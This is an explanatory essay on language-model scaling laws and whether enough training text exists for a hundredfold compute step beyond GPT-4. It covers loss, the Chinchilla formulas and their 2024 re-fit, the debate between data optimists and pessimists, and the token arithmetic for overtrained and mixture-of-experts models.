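# Is there enough good training data to keep scaling language models? The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and after

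## What do model size, training data and loss have to do with each other?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and such models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2020, developers have improved them mainly by making them bigger. This requires more text as well as more chips, because a bigger model has to learn from more writing to benefit from its extra size. The supply of writing is large but finite, and much of it is poor. How much growth it can support depends on how a model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the errors it makes are related.

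### Predicting the next token

A language model learns by predicting the next word in ordinary text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and early in training those probabilities are close to random. The original text supplies the answer, presumably "right", so nobody has to label anything by hand. A procedure called backpropagation then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that "right" would get a higher probability next time, and the model moves on to the next word. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this cycle as "guessing, checking, and updating". The numbers that backpropagation adjusts are called parameters, and a model's size is the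 number of parameters it has.

The model predicts tokens, the units into which software called a tokenizer cuts text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token in English. The ratio varies with the tokenizer and the language. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

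### Training compute

Every token that passes through a model in training costs arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the total for a training run is its training compute. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Kaplan and colleagues explain that the 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

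The AI company DeepMind built Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which comes to 3.2 × 10²³. Chinchilla is smaller but took nearly twice the compute because it was trained on more than four times as much text. The figures for both models come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla. It also compares the multiplication shortcut with a full count of operations for six models and finds a difference of at most 10%.

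The formula needs one adjustment for many newer models. A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N must count only those active parameters. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this version of the formula.

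### How loss measures error

Developers score a model's predictions by its loss, and lower is better. At each point in a test text, they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and compute its negative natural logarithm. This error is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.22 for 0.8 and 2.30 for 0.1, so it rises steeply as the probability approaches 0. The loss is the average error over the whole text.

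Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the right ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. The errors are 0.69, 0.11, 2.30 and 0.51, and their average, the loss, is 0.90. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.5, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

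The test text has to be held out, meaning kept out of the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by having memorised it. This is hard when the training data include much of the public web, so OpenAI tests on its internal code. In a video about GPT-4.5, from which Lockwood transcribed extracts, a member of the team said this code makes a good test text because it is something "we know is not out there".

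### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that loss falls as a power law as models grow. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. With enough text available, each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by 0.95. Loss also followed a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so a hundred times more compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about a fifth. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, fitted to past training runs and used to predict larger ones.

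The curve cannot run down to zero. Some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader: the name of a character who has just walked in, say, or the last digits of a phone number. Kaplan and colleagues already noted that loss had to level off somewhere, though their runs showed no sign of it. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the floor into their formula, which they fitted to more than 400 training runs:

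L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the floor, an estimate of the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too few training tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives about 1.94. Keeping the model at 70 billion parameters and giving it ten times more text would bring the loss to 1.86. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 1.82, and a third to 1.80. Each step takes ten times as much text as the one before and lowers the loss by roughly half as much. Even with unlimited text, this model's loss would not fall below 1.77, because the term for its size does not shrink.

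Conversely, if a developer keeps adding parameters while the supply of text stays the same, nearly all of the model's remaining error will eventually be due to the third term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, calls such a model data-limited. It also cautions that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. An extrapolation to a hundred times more compute than anyone has tried is therefore a forecast that could be wrong.

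The floor of 1.69 applies only to one mixture of text and one tokenizer. Recent OpenAI models have losses below 0.8 on the company's own code, but comparing that figure with 1.69 would be meaningless. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said Microsoft could compare one of its models directly with OpenAI's only because it had the same test text and tokenizer. For other comparisons, he suggested measuring error per byte of text instead of per token.

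Loss matters because lower loss has tended to go with greater ability, but the link is loose. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki also concedes that OpenAI does not know the lowest loss a model could reach on its own test text. He expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach that limit, but each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, a flattening loss curve would be weak evidence that models had stopped getting more useful.

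### Pretraining and post-training

All of this concerns pretraining, the first and traditionally by far the larger stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. OpenAI says that pretraining a single new model can occupy a supercomputer for months. The resulting model can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a math problem or fixing a program and is trained to repeat what worked.

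Pretraining loss does not measure this second stage, as Kaplan (2026) states explicitly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the lead author on the 2020 scaling laws, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. Pachocki gives the example of letting a model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which makes it far more capable but does not lower its loss.

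According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. That began to change around September 2024, when developers learned to make good use of much more post-training. Post-training needs its own data, mainly tasks with answers that a computer can check, which also take time to design and collect. But the worry about running out of text is about pretraining, and a model can improve a good deal without more pretraining.

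### Pools, filters and epochs

The D in the formulas is the number of tokens, and a token from a physics textbook counts the same as one from a page of spam. The formulas reflect quality only through their fitted constants, which hold for the kind of text the experimenters used. In practice, developers put a lot of work into choosing their training text.

They start from a data pool, the raw collected text before any documents are removed. The text of all the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, is one such pool. A filter is a rule or a program that decides which documents stay. The dataset in the 2020 scaling paper was made with a very simple filter. The pool was the web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and the filter kept a page only if the link had earned at least 3 "karma", Reddit's points for approval by other users. Kaplan and colleagues took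 this as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The filter left 20.3 million documents, which contained the 22.9 billion tokens mentioned above, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 trained on in the same year.

The usable fraction is the share of a data pool that a filter keeps. If too little remains, a developer can train on it more than once, and each full pass over a training set is an epoch. The number of epochs can vary by source within one training run. Chinchilla, for instance, went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training but used only 13% of the available code from the hosting site GitHub.

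The number of training tokens a developer has is the size of the pool, times the usable fraction, times the number of epochs. A pool of 100 trillion tokens, a filter that keeps 3% of it and four epochs would make 12 trillion training tokens. This figure somewhat overstates the supply, because a model can't be assumed to learn as much from a second reading of a text as from the first. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on web text and program code, but their finding covers only training of up to one epoch.

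### What a GPT number stands for

OpenAI's model numbers roughly indicate how much compute was used. In the GPT-4.5 video, a team member said the company had "used the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Epoch AI describes the same pattern, with GPT-5 as the exception. A half step means ten times as much compute, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. GPT-4.5 fits this pattern, as Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that it had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4.

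The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 can only be checked roughly, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow uses unconfirmed reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 70 times the figure for GPT-3. An estimate from the reported number of chips and the length of the training run gives a similar result. This roughly fits the convention that each full GPT number means 100 times more compute. A full step beyond GPT-4 would then require a pretraining run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, whatever the resulting model was called.

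Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a developer could put the whole hundredfold increase into size and train on the same amount of text. The scaling law shows why that would be inefficient. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold step means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. By early 2025, text was already becoming a constraint at OpenAI. A researcher said in the same video that compute had been the constraint up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on the work was "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. Taking the hundredfold step efficiently therefore depends on whether anyone can find ten times the text that went into GPT-4, and whether that text would be good enough to lower the loss as the formula predicts.

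## What do optimists and pessimists about data claim?

People were already arguing about whether training text would run out when GPT-4 was less than a year old. The fullest early statement of both cases is Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?*, from December 2023. Patel, a podcast host, wrote it as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. Their debate extends beyond the next model to whether scaling could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. Some of the 2023 figures are now out of date, but people still use most of the arguments.

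### The Skeptic's case

The Skeptic expects high-quality text to run out within about a year. The Skeptic also considers how much text it would take to train a model reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper, which the Skeptic treats as the minimum for AI that could take over AI research. Patel puts the training compute for such a model at about 10³⁵ FLOP. Using that much compute efficiently would require 100,000 times as much text as seemed to exist, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The Skeptic worries that people hear "five orders of magnitude" as "five times" and think a couple of twofold improvements would close the gap.

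At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10³⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters on 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. That is roughly 45,000 times the 13 trillion tokens in the unconfirmed reports about GPT-4, so Patel's 100,000 is the right order of magnitude. But 10³⁵ FLOP is nearly five full GPT steps beyond GPT-4, and a single step takes only ten times the text. The Skeptic could therefore be right about the scientific paper but wrong about GPT-4's successor. The 10³⁵ estimate is also shaky, because it extends a curve more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest models of the time and assumes a scaled-up 2023 model with no new methods.

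The Skeptic accepts that developers could stretch the supply of data by finding more efficient algorithms, adding images and video, training for several epochs or presenting the material in a better order. But the Skeptic argues that these are one-off gains, while the demand for text keeps growing with compute. A new model design is also unlikely to help enough, in the Skeptic's view, because it would have to improve learning efficiency by more than the move from LSTMs, a design from the 1990s, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The Skeptic concludes that this leaves only synthetic data, meaning training text that models write.

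The precedent people had in mind was self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did to master the board game Go. The Skeptic sees two obstacles to doing the same with language. First, a Go program can tell whether it won, but there is no equivalent test for a new line of reasoning, and the Skeptic says that language models had so far been unable to correct their own reasoning. Second, AlphaGo needed an enormous amount of compute just to search among moves in Go, and a language model would have to search among possible thoughts. The Skeptic also says that reinforcement learning had only brought out or suppressed abilities that models already had, and that nobody had shown it could add new ones.

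The last argument is about how models learn, so finding more text would not answer it. After the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, a model could know that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and still not know that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. The Skeptic takes this as a sign that models generalise poorly, failing to apply what they have learned to new cases. If 20,000 years of input is not enough, then 100,000 times as much, or two billion years, may not be enough either.

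### The Believer's case

The Believer replies that models seem to use data inefficiently mainly because of the text developers train them on. Most of that text is "irrelevant e-commerce junk", and predicting the next token has little to do with the work people want from the models. Even so, this crude method produced GPT-4 for about 0.03% of Microsoft's yearly revenue. The Believer also thinks the comparison with human learners is unfair, because people are born with knowledge that evolution has compressed into their genes.

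This argument supports both sides. If most of the web is junk, a model might learn much more from each token of better text, but there is also much less good text than the size of the web suggests. Patel's essay doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

The Believer says that the lack of public evidence for synthetic data in 2023 meant little, because GPT-4 had been out for eight months, other companies had only just matched it, and researchers were starting to try self-play with models that good. The Believer also explains how training on synthetic data might work. If a model manages a 500-line change to a program once in 100 attempts, the developer can reward that success, and further training might raise the rate to 10 in 100 and then to 90 in 100. The developer can then set 1,000-line tasks.

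For tasks without an automatic check, the model would have to be the judge. The Believer argues that it need not judge perfectly, as long as it is better at judging reasoning than at producing it. Patel thought this was already true because GPT-4 seemed better at explaining why an answer was wrong than at finding the right one. Another example is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This is a good reply for programs and mathematical proofs, where errors tend to be easy to see, but a weaker one for something like a historical argument, where a model may miss a mistake in someone else's draft that it would have made itself.

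Finally, the Believer expects the trend in performance to continue. Benchmark results had improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Skeptic answers that common benchmarks mostly test memorised facts, and points to SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems. GPT-4 scored 1.7% on it and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 4.8%. But in November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that the company's latest model got about 50%.

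A bigger problem with the trend is that it comes from a period when developers could always add fresh text along with compute. *The data wall is important*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who simply extend the line ignore that data, one of the inputs that determine it, is running out. Amodei is an optimist, but his description of scaling supports this objection. In the same podcast, he compares it to a chemical reaction with three ingredients: bigger networks, longer training and more data. The reaction stops if one ingredient is increased without the others.

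Patel sided with the Believer, with reservations. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. He did not think there was enough text, and wrote that models would never get near the lowest possible loss unless self-play or synthetic data worked. To give a 70% chance, he must have thought it at least fairly likely that one of them would. He acknowledged that he had little published evidence for this, because the AI companies had stopped publishing much of their research. He assumed that their unpublished research would make him expect AGI sooner.

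### How close was the limit?

In 2024 the argument moved from a distant goal to the text developers already had. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AGI by about 2027 but treated the "data wall" as a serious threat to that forecast. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he noted that Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl held over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates alone left about 30 trillion. Aschenbrenner concluded that Llama 3 was already using basically all of the data. By his own numbers it was using about half, which leaves room only for a doubling. Code was scarcer, with an estimated few trillion tokens in public GitHub repositories.

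Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, were more pessimistic about scaling in general. In mid-2024 they wrote that there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI, and that developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left or might already be done. They also questioned whether new sources would multiply the supply of data. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video, which would yield about 30 trillion tokens if every minute contained speech at a typical 150 words a minute. But most of the videos have little or no usable speech, so Narayanan and Kapoor put the real total far below the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. They expected that removing duplicates and poor material would cut the total by at least another factor of ten.

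They did not think it made sense to ask when the text would run out, because more is always available at a higher price. Copyright holders had begun to ask for payment, and the public might object to how companies collect data. On this view, a developer slows down when the next trillion tokens cost more than they are worth, which could happen long before all the text has been used.

The best-known pessimistic statement came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading figure in scaling. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he told the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024, according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that compute keeps growing while data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the field had reached peak data. He predicted only the end of this training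 method, without giving a date, and Low (2024) reported that he also believed existing data could take AI further.

The comparison with fossil fuel is also imperfect, because training on a text doesn't use it up. The Decoder pointed out that people can copy data files but not oil, and suggested that Sutskever was more likely worried about how much knowledge a model can extract from them. If so, the limit depends on how much more a model learns from repeated training on the same text.

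Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training on LessWrong, reached a much more optimistic estimate by relying on repeated data. In December 2024 he started from a raw Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens and guessed that at least 50 trillion of them were of some use. Training on these for five epochs would give 250 trillion training tokens. Nesov assumed that a very large model should be trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 4 trillion parameters. By the usual formula, the run would take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as a full step beyond GPT-4. He thought developers might reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 15 epochs and some loss of quality. In a later comment, after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, he wrote that data should not be a problem for pretraining until after 2026. He added that AI companies had foreseen the problem years ahead and had almost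 certainly prepared for it.

Nesov's result depends heavily on the 50 trillion tokens, which are about a fifth of the pool. The compute for the largest efficient run grows with the square of the amount of text, because parameters grow along with text. If only 3% of the pool were good enough, the same calculation would give about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only six or seven times the compute of GPT-4 and far short of a full step. Nesov and a pessimist could agree about the size of the web and about repetition, and still disagree about GPT-5 because they would discard different pages.

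Formal forecasts had wide ranges too. Fortune (2024) reported in June that Epoch AI expected public text to run out in two to eight years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use.

### Could developers get around it?

Amodei has been the most prominent optimist, but his statements are hedged. In August 2023, in Patel's interview *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he said that on a naive view "we're not that far from running out of data". But he guessed that this would not block progress, because there were many sources of data and ways to generate more. He would not go into details, and added that it might be better if data did hold progress back.

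By November 2024 Amodei was calling it "definitely possible" that developers would run out of data, though he would still bet against it. He told Lex Fridman that the internet has hundreds of trillions of words, but that much of this is repetitive or written to attract search engines, and in future some of it might come from AI. This time he suggested that models could get around the problem by writing more text of the kind developers already have, or by reasoning step by step and learning from the results through reinforcement learning. As a precedent he cited AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that became better at Go than any human without seeing a human game. Amodei put no percentage on the risk in either interview. He also told Fridman that scaling laws are "empirical regularities" and that he was not certain they would continue, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes from a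 Bloomberg report.

Aschenbrenner was optimistic because he thought models could learn much more from the same text if developers could train them to study it as a student does. He compared existing training to skimming a mathematics textbook once at great speed. A student reads a few pages, thinks about them, talks to friends, tries some problems, fails and tries again. He thought that training models this way might more than make up for the shortage of text, since developers were spending most of their training compute on poor material. But he also saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall, and wrote that the data problem made any forecast much more uncertain, in both directions.

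Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that synthetic data could replace human text in bulk. As far as they could tell, developers were using it to fill particular gaps, such as in mathematics, code or languages with little written material. They accepted that self-play had worked very well in Go, and thought it might work for code. But a game is a closed world with clear rules, and they expected such fields to be the exception.

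None of these people could cite published results from the leading companies. Aschenbrenner took insiders' confidence as one reason to expect a solution. The LessWrong post argues against this inference because companies that need investors would sound confident whether or not they had solved the problem. Amodei's early refusal to give details is consistent with both possibilities, so only results could show whether the companies had a solution.

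One reply to *The data wall is important* says that the real issue is how much a model learns from each token, not whether text runs out, because a developer can always repeat text. Better training material would therefore be worth having even if fresh text were unlimited. Much of the later debate followed this argument. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei accepted that it is a puzzle why models need so much more data than people, but thought that it probably did not matter. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) is about what happens once AI systems are improving AI. Companies now use human experts to improve their data, which will stop working when models are better than the experts. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to stop it, partly because reinforcement learning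 can already produce data of better than human quality.

### Claims that can be tested

The optimists say yes to each of the following, and the pessimists doubt at least one:

- After careful filtering, the text that developers can get amounts to about ten times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, counting a few epochs.
- A model that reads good text several times reaches nearly the same loss as one that reads the same number of fresh tokens.
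- With equal compute, a model trained on a small amount of selected text does better than one trained on much more ordinary web text, and this still holds for the largest models.
- Adding text written by models to a fixed stock of human text improves a new model more than repeating the human text does.
- After reinforcement learning, a model can solve problems that it could not solve before, even in a very large number of attempts.
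- In the largest pretraining runs, loss on unseen text keeps falling at least as fast as earlier scaling laws predict.

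## How many tokens would a full step beyond GPT-4 need?

By OpenAI's convention, a full step beyond GPT-4 means a hundred times its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it did not take that step. Hardware is less of an obstacle than it was. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest site can do more than 20 such runs a month, so a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would take about five months there. The scaling law behind Chinchilla can be used to calculate how much text that run would need.

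### The best split between size and text

In general form, the law that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed is:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the lowest possible loss, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters (N) and too few training tokens (D). The five constants E, A, B, a and b come from experiments.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute C has to choose N and D so that 6 × N × D = C. Doubling the parameters then halves the tokens, so one of the two error terms shrinks while the other grows. At the best split, a small shift of compute from text to size gains exactly as much on the first term as it loses on the second. Calculus turns that condition into:

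a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

Together with the compute formula, this fixes how both quantities grow:

N grows as C^(b/(a+b)), and D grows as C^(a/(a+b))

If a and b are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute then requires ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured the growth rates in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text. They also varied the model size within each of nine compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted the formula to all the results. The three exponents for tokens were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the text needed by 10 to 12.

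The 2020 scaling laws implied an exponent of only 0.27, which would make the increase in tokens about 3.5 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. Losses measured partway through, before the rate had come down, were higher than a shorter run with a suitable schedule would have reached. This biased the comparison towards making models larger rather than training them on more data.

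DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

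### The 2024 re-fit

Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants that DeepMind published implied that about 70 would have been best. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

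The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

With the new constants, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla and with DeepMind's other two methods. A hundredfold increase in compute needs 9.4 times the text. The loss floor is higher than the original 1.69, and the data term falls faster as text is added. The individual constants are still uncertain (the data term's coefficient is 2085, with a standard error of 1293), so small differences in predicted loss are not very reliable.

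The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. Other formulas may extrapolate better. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), a modified law had less than half the error of Chinchilla's when predicting the effect of larger datasets. Better data can also lower the ratio, as it did in 2024 work by Bi and colleagues (cited by Besiroglu and colleagues), so a developer with excellent text might need somewhat less of it.

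### The arithmetic for one generation

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the estimate low-precision. Rounding to 2 × 10²⁵ is good enough here.

At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D / 20, and the compute formula becomes C = 0.3 × D². Dividing 2 × 10²⁵ by 0.3 and taking the square root gives 8.2 trillion tokens, for a model of about 410 billion parameters. A hundred times as much compute gives 82 trillion tokens and 4.1 trillion parameters.

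The unconfirmed figure for GPT-4, 13 trillion tokens, is higher. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) relays it from a leaked report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, also gives 13 trillion for models of GPT-4's class, but it derives that number by assuming 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 20-to-1 rule, so it doesn't independently support the leak. If the leak is right and OpenAI kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a full step would take about 130 trillion tokens.

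Either way, a full step needs one order of magnitude more tokens. The Skeptic's figure of five orders of magnitude came from a target of 10³⁵ FLOP, about 5 billion times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the data available by 2030 would allow training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The Skeptic's target is 500 times the top of that range, but the bottom is 30 times the compute needed for a full step beyond GPT-4.

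### What happens if the text does not grow

Suppose a developer spends the hundredfold increase entirely on parameters and keeps the 8.2 trillion tokens. The re-fitted formula gives these losses:

| Training run | Size term, A / N^a | Data term, B / D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.044 | 0.039 | 1.901 |
| 100 times the compute, all spent on parameters | 0.009 | 0.039 | 1.866 |
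| 100 times the compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.020 | 0.017 | 1.854 |

The model with no extra text still gets about three quarters of the improvement. But a well-balanced run could match it with only 22 times GPT-4's compute, so almost four fifths of its compute is wasted. Its loss also has little room left to fall. The data term stays at 0.039 however many parameters the developer adds, so the loss can't go below 1.857, and the balanced model's loss is already lower than that. A second hundredfold increase in compute without new text would lower the loss by only a third as much as a balanced one.

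Even this is probably too optimistic. The run would have 0.2 tokens per parameter, and the formula works worst for models trained on very little text for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were far higher than those of similar runs. The formula was also fitted to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, while this one would have 41 trillion.

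A smaller shortage does much less harm, because the loss changes slowly near the best split. Patel wrote in a footnote to the Skeptic's case that departing from the Chinchilla ratio can make up for a slight lack of data, but not for a shortage of five orders of magnitude.

### Why developers use more text than the rule suggests

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. A developer also has to pay for running the model, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token generated. A smaller model trained on more tokens can therefore be cheaper overall. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, the SemiAnalysis report behind the GPT-4 leak, put the cost of running models at several times that of training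 them. They considered it sensible to go well past the Chinchilla ratio for any model a company means to release.

This is overtraining, and it increases the demand for text. At fixed compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters tenfold multiplies the tokens by the square root of ten, about 3.2, and divides the parameters by the same number.

| Tokens per parameter | At GPT-4's compute | At 100 times GPT-4's compute |
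|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 8.2 trillion tokens, 410 billion parameters | 82 trillion tokens, 4.1 trillion parameters |
| 100 | 18 trillion tokens, 180 billion parameters | 183 trillion tokens, 1.8 trillion parameters |
| 200 | 26 trillion tokens, 130 billion parameters | 258 trillion tokens, 1.3 trillion parameters |
| 2,000 | 82 trillion tokens, 41 billion parameters | 816 trillion tokens, 410 billion parameters |

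The increase in loss is modest. By the re-fitted formula, the large run with 200 tokens per parameter does as well as a compute-optimal run with a little under 60% of its compute. In return, generating each token takes less than a third as much compute as it would with a compute-optimal model trained on the same compute budget. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people will usually accept that trade.

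Reinforcement learning is a further reason to prefer small models. The model has to generate a great many attempts at each task before training can reward the good ones, so the developer runs it heavily long before release. Many products now also have a model try a problem several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines how repeated attempts change the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. It fits scaling laws to 106 small models, gives each the same compute for answering questions, and counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, and the best choice moved to models far smaller and far more overtrained than Chinchilla's rule suggests. Models trained this way did beat the Chinchilla-style ones. But all of the models had under a billion parameters,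 and the scoring is realistic only if somebody can recognise the right answer among the attempts.

Estimates of how far the leading companies overtrain are guesswork. In an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope reasoned that total cost tends to be lowest when a company spends about equally on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users. Model size cancels out of that comparison, so a model should be pretrained on roughly as many tokens as it will later generate. Pope guessed that a model generates 50 million tokens a second for two months, or about 200 trillion in total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that is about 100 times the Chinchilla amount. Patel, the host, had heard a rumour of 150 trillion training tokens but said it was not well sourced. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) repeats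 the figure of up to 100 times without giving a source.

Training 100 billion active parameters on 200 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only six times GPT-4's compute. If these guesses are close, a company that kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters for a full hundredfold increase in compute would need more than 800 trillion tokens. It would want most of them to make the model cheap to run, and could use fewer if text ran short.

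### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the calculation because they use only some of their parameters on each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral, an open model with 47 billion parameters, as its example. In each layer, a small component called a router sends each token to two of eight "experts", so only about 13 billion parameters are used to process it. Compute depends on those 13 billion, but the amount the model can store depends on all 47 billion.

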